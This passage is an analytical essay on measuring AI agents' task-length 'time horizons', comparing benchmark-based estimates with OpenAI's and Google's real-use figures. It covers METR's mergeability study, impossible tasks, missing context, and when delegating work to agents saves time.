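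Naam compares a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours with figures from OpenAI and Google, taking Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark-based horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents are automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. According to FutureSearch (2026), the model card lists Google's critical capability levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached". These findings are consistent with short horizons in daily use, but they don't confirm the nine-minute figure. Agents could complete many four-hour tasks without speeding up research much if people still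 had to do the slowest parts.

The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate of the horizon that METR might have measured for the best models available on September 1. It is converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The figure for delegated tasks is also an estimate. It uses agents' success rates on those tasks to calculate the task length at which they would succeed 80% of the time.

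### How much rests on the 80%

OpenAI's two bands are enough for a rough version of Naam's calculation. Take the geometric midpoints of the bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task lengths, and fit METR's formula to the two success rates for each month:

| | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but it is far below the shortest task in either band, so it depends almost entirely on the slope of the curve. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. The worse results would have lengthened the horizon because a steeper curve rises faster towards 80% as tasks get shorter. The 50% horizon would have barely changed, from 2.2 to 2.3 hours. OpenAI's September analysis covered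 several length bands, and success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better basis for an 80% horizon than either calculation.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. By this rough calculation, the 80% horizon grew only about 30% in seven months, which is consistent with that claim. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same period, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and the change in what people delegate could explain a difference in either direction.

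The ratio of 33 seems about right for what it compares. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports an average slope (β) of about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 29 times the 16 minutes. The gap at 50% is smaller but still large, with 40 hours being about 18 times 2.2 hours.

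The ratios of 133 and 177 deserve much less weight. They compare OpenAI's and Google's records with the best model from any company, which those companies' researchers may not have been using. The 26.7-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the 50% horizon METR later reported in November. At the same slope, a system with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, more than three times METR's figure. Naam also gives ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, but these test a forecast rather than a benchmark.

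### Impossible tasks and imperfect people

Naam responds to the objections that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The second objection does little to weaken the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models with themselves, but the third is more serious.

A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change, or to find a speedup that doesn't exist. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks like these. Suppose a system has a 40-hour horizon on tasks that can be done, with a β of 0.6, but 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones:

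0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

log2(h / t) = ln(0.94 / 0.06) / 0.6 ≈ 4.6

t = 40 / 2^4.6 ≈ 1.6 hours

The impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon from 8 hours to a fifth of that, but the 50% horizon only from 40 hours to about 26. A modest number of impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but very little at 50%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its tasks were impossible.

Errors in the estimated task lengths would have a similar effect. If some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band really take a person 20 minutes and others take two days, the success rates in neighboring bands move closer together, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80% horizon. A model that estimates task lengths, as in Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex, could make such errors.

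An 80% success rate may also be more than people would achieve. Epoch AI, in an essay on METR's original paper, notes that the people METR hired succeeded on only about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks. Many failed because they lacked the expertise or because they gave up early, which their pay scheme encouraged, so 50% is too low an estimate for a skilled colleague. Still, OpenAI's 46% should be compared with how often a colleague would complete the same requests without asking a follow-up question.

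### Knowing the code and the context

METR's human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A researcher who delegates a task often wrote some of the code and knows where to look.

Suppose a newcomer needs ten hours to fix a bug, seven of them to learn how the program works, so someone who already knows the program needs only three. The bug is a ten-hour task by METR's standard and a three-hour task by the researcher's, although the agent has the same work to do. If this proportion held for every task, METR's 40 hours would correspond to 12 hours for someone who knows the code, which is between five and six times OpenAI's 2.2 hours rather than 18 times. This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates also describe someone who knows the code.

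Missing context makes a task harder for an agent but not much longer for a person. Epoch AI gives the example of email, which people still write themselves even though models write well and most emails take far less than an hour. An agent asked to answer a job offer may not know whether the user wants the job or is free for a call on Thursday. The user already knows both, so the missing facts add nothing to the human time.

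Software projects have many facts like these. An engineer may know that another team depends on a strange-looking function, or that a customer will complain if a report's format changes. If the user supplies such a fact in one message, the agent may finish the job, but the run no longer counts as a success without intervention. The interruptions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggest that this happens often.

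Companies can make ordinary work more like a benchmark by writing down some of this knowledge and giving agents access to more of their systems, but that also takes time. Epoch AI points out that fully automating email might require records of people's in-person conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

METR tried to capture such differences in its original paper by scoring tasks for "messiness". It listed 16 ways real tasks tend to differ from benchmark tasks, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, and counted how many applied to each task. A build like gotree is clean by this standard because the agent can check its work against the original program.

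### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

An agent can understand a task and write working code that the project's maintainers would reject. METR measured this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now far behind the best models. METR's *Research Update* covers 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's code using the maintainers' tests, which it had hidden from the agent.

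The agent passed all the tests on 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or similar matters.

These problems were often easy to fix individually, but every reviewed run had at least three of the five kinds METR looked for. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The agent had therefore done a useful amount of the work, even though it scored zero for finished work.

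The experiment separates the effect of scoring from that of difficulty. On METR's usual suite, the same model succeeded on about 50% of one-hour tasks, close to the 38% on slightly longer ones. So the core programming in these projects was no harder than in the benchmark. Most of the drop to zero came from scoring the code on whether a maintainer could use it.

The sample is small, though. If the true share of mergeable code had been 18%, METR would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 15. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the submissions, and they describe their repair times as very rough. The agent's scaffold was basic. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, while a script for one person's use might need no documentation.

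By 2026 the best agents were writing most of the code at companies such as Twill, so a result of zero no longer describes them. But a growing share of Twill's work went to tests and other checks, which suggests that code that worked still wasn't always code a company could keep.

Newer models still fall short of the standards people apply to their colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 65%. In an earlier attempt in February, an Epoch AI researcher found that AI failed all of his tasks.

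The models satisfied 65% of a rubric. Like the share of tests a program passes, this figure doesn't show how much of the work was ready to use.

### Horizons in other fields

Time horizons also vary by field, even where automatic scoring works well. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and math contests, but only a minute or two for operating a computer through its normal interface.

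Some of that difference may have come from poor tools. The paper "OSWorld", which introduced a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR also found that time horizons on computer use were growing about as fast as those on software, but were roughly two years behind. The figures from 2025 are therefore too low for current agents, though the difference between fields is more likely to have lasted.

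METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them convenient for training. METR didn't know how much easier benchmarks were than real work, or whether the gap would grow.

Price can't replace human time as a guide to difficulty either. In a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant connection between what a job paid and how often OpenAI's o1 completed it, so a company can't conclude from an agent's success on a $1,000 job that the agent will complete most $500 jobs.

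Chess is an extreme case of a human-time figure that doesn't carry over to other work. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which the same reasoning, applied to chess, would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, even though they couldn't do an hour of office work.

### Using a build's human time to plan other work

The human time for a build applies best to another job with an exact specification, tests that cover what the customer cares about, and little need for knowledge that isn't in the files. A company moving a well-tested command-line tool to another language could reasonably start from Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, adjusted for size. The work is of the same kind, and the company would find out quickly if the agent failed.

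The same figure of 2 to 17 weeks is very weak evidence of whether an agent can spend a month improving a company's main product. That work may involve unwritten requirements, other teams and code that people will maintain for years. The company would do better to ask an engineer who knows the product how long each change would take, then check how often agents complete changes of that length in its own code.

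A low success rate can still make delegation worthwhile. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours. Writing the request takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 20, a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, and a successful one needs no repair. Delegating then saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 19% of the time:

35 minutes / 180 minutes ≈ 19%

The engineer would save about 6 minutes per task at OpenAI's March rate of 23%, and 48 minutes at the October rate of 46%. Agents would therefore be useful for three-hour tasks here, although an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would suggest otherwise. But if a failure looks like a success and takes two days to discover, the engineer could lose time even at a 90% success rate.

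A team can measure its own success rate by asking the engineer who would otherwise do each job to estimate how long it would take, before the agent starts. The team then records whether it used the result and how many minutes people spent helping, checking and making repairs. After 50 three-hour tasks, a success rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the rate is above the 19% threshold for delegation, but not to tell whether a new model is five points better than the last.
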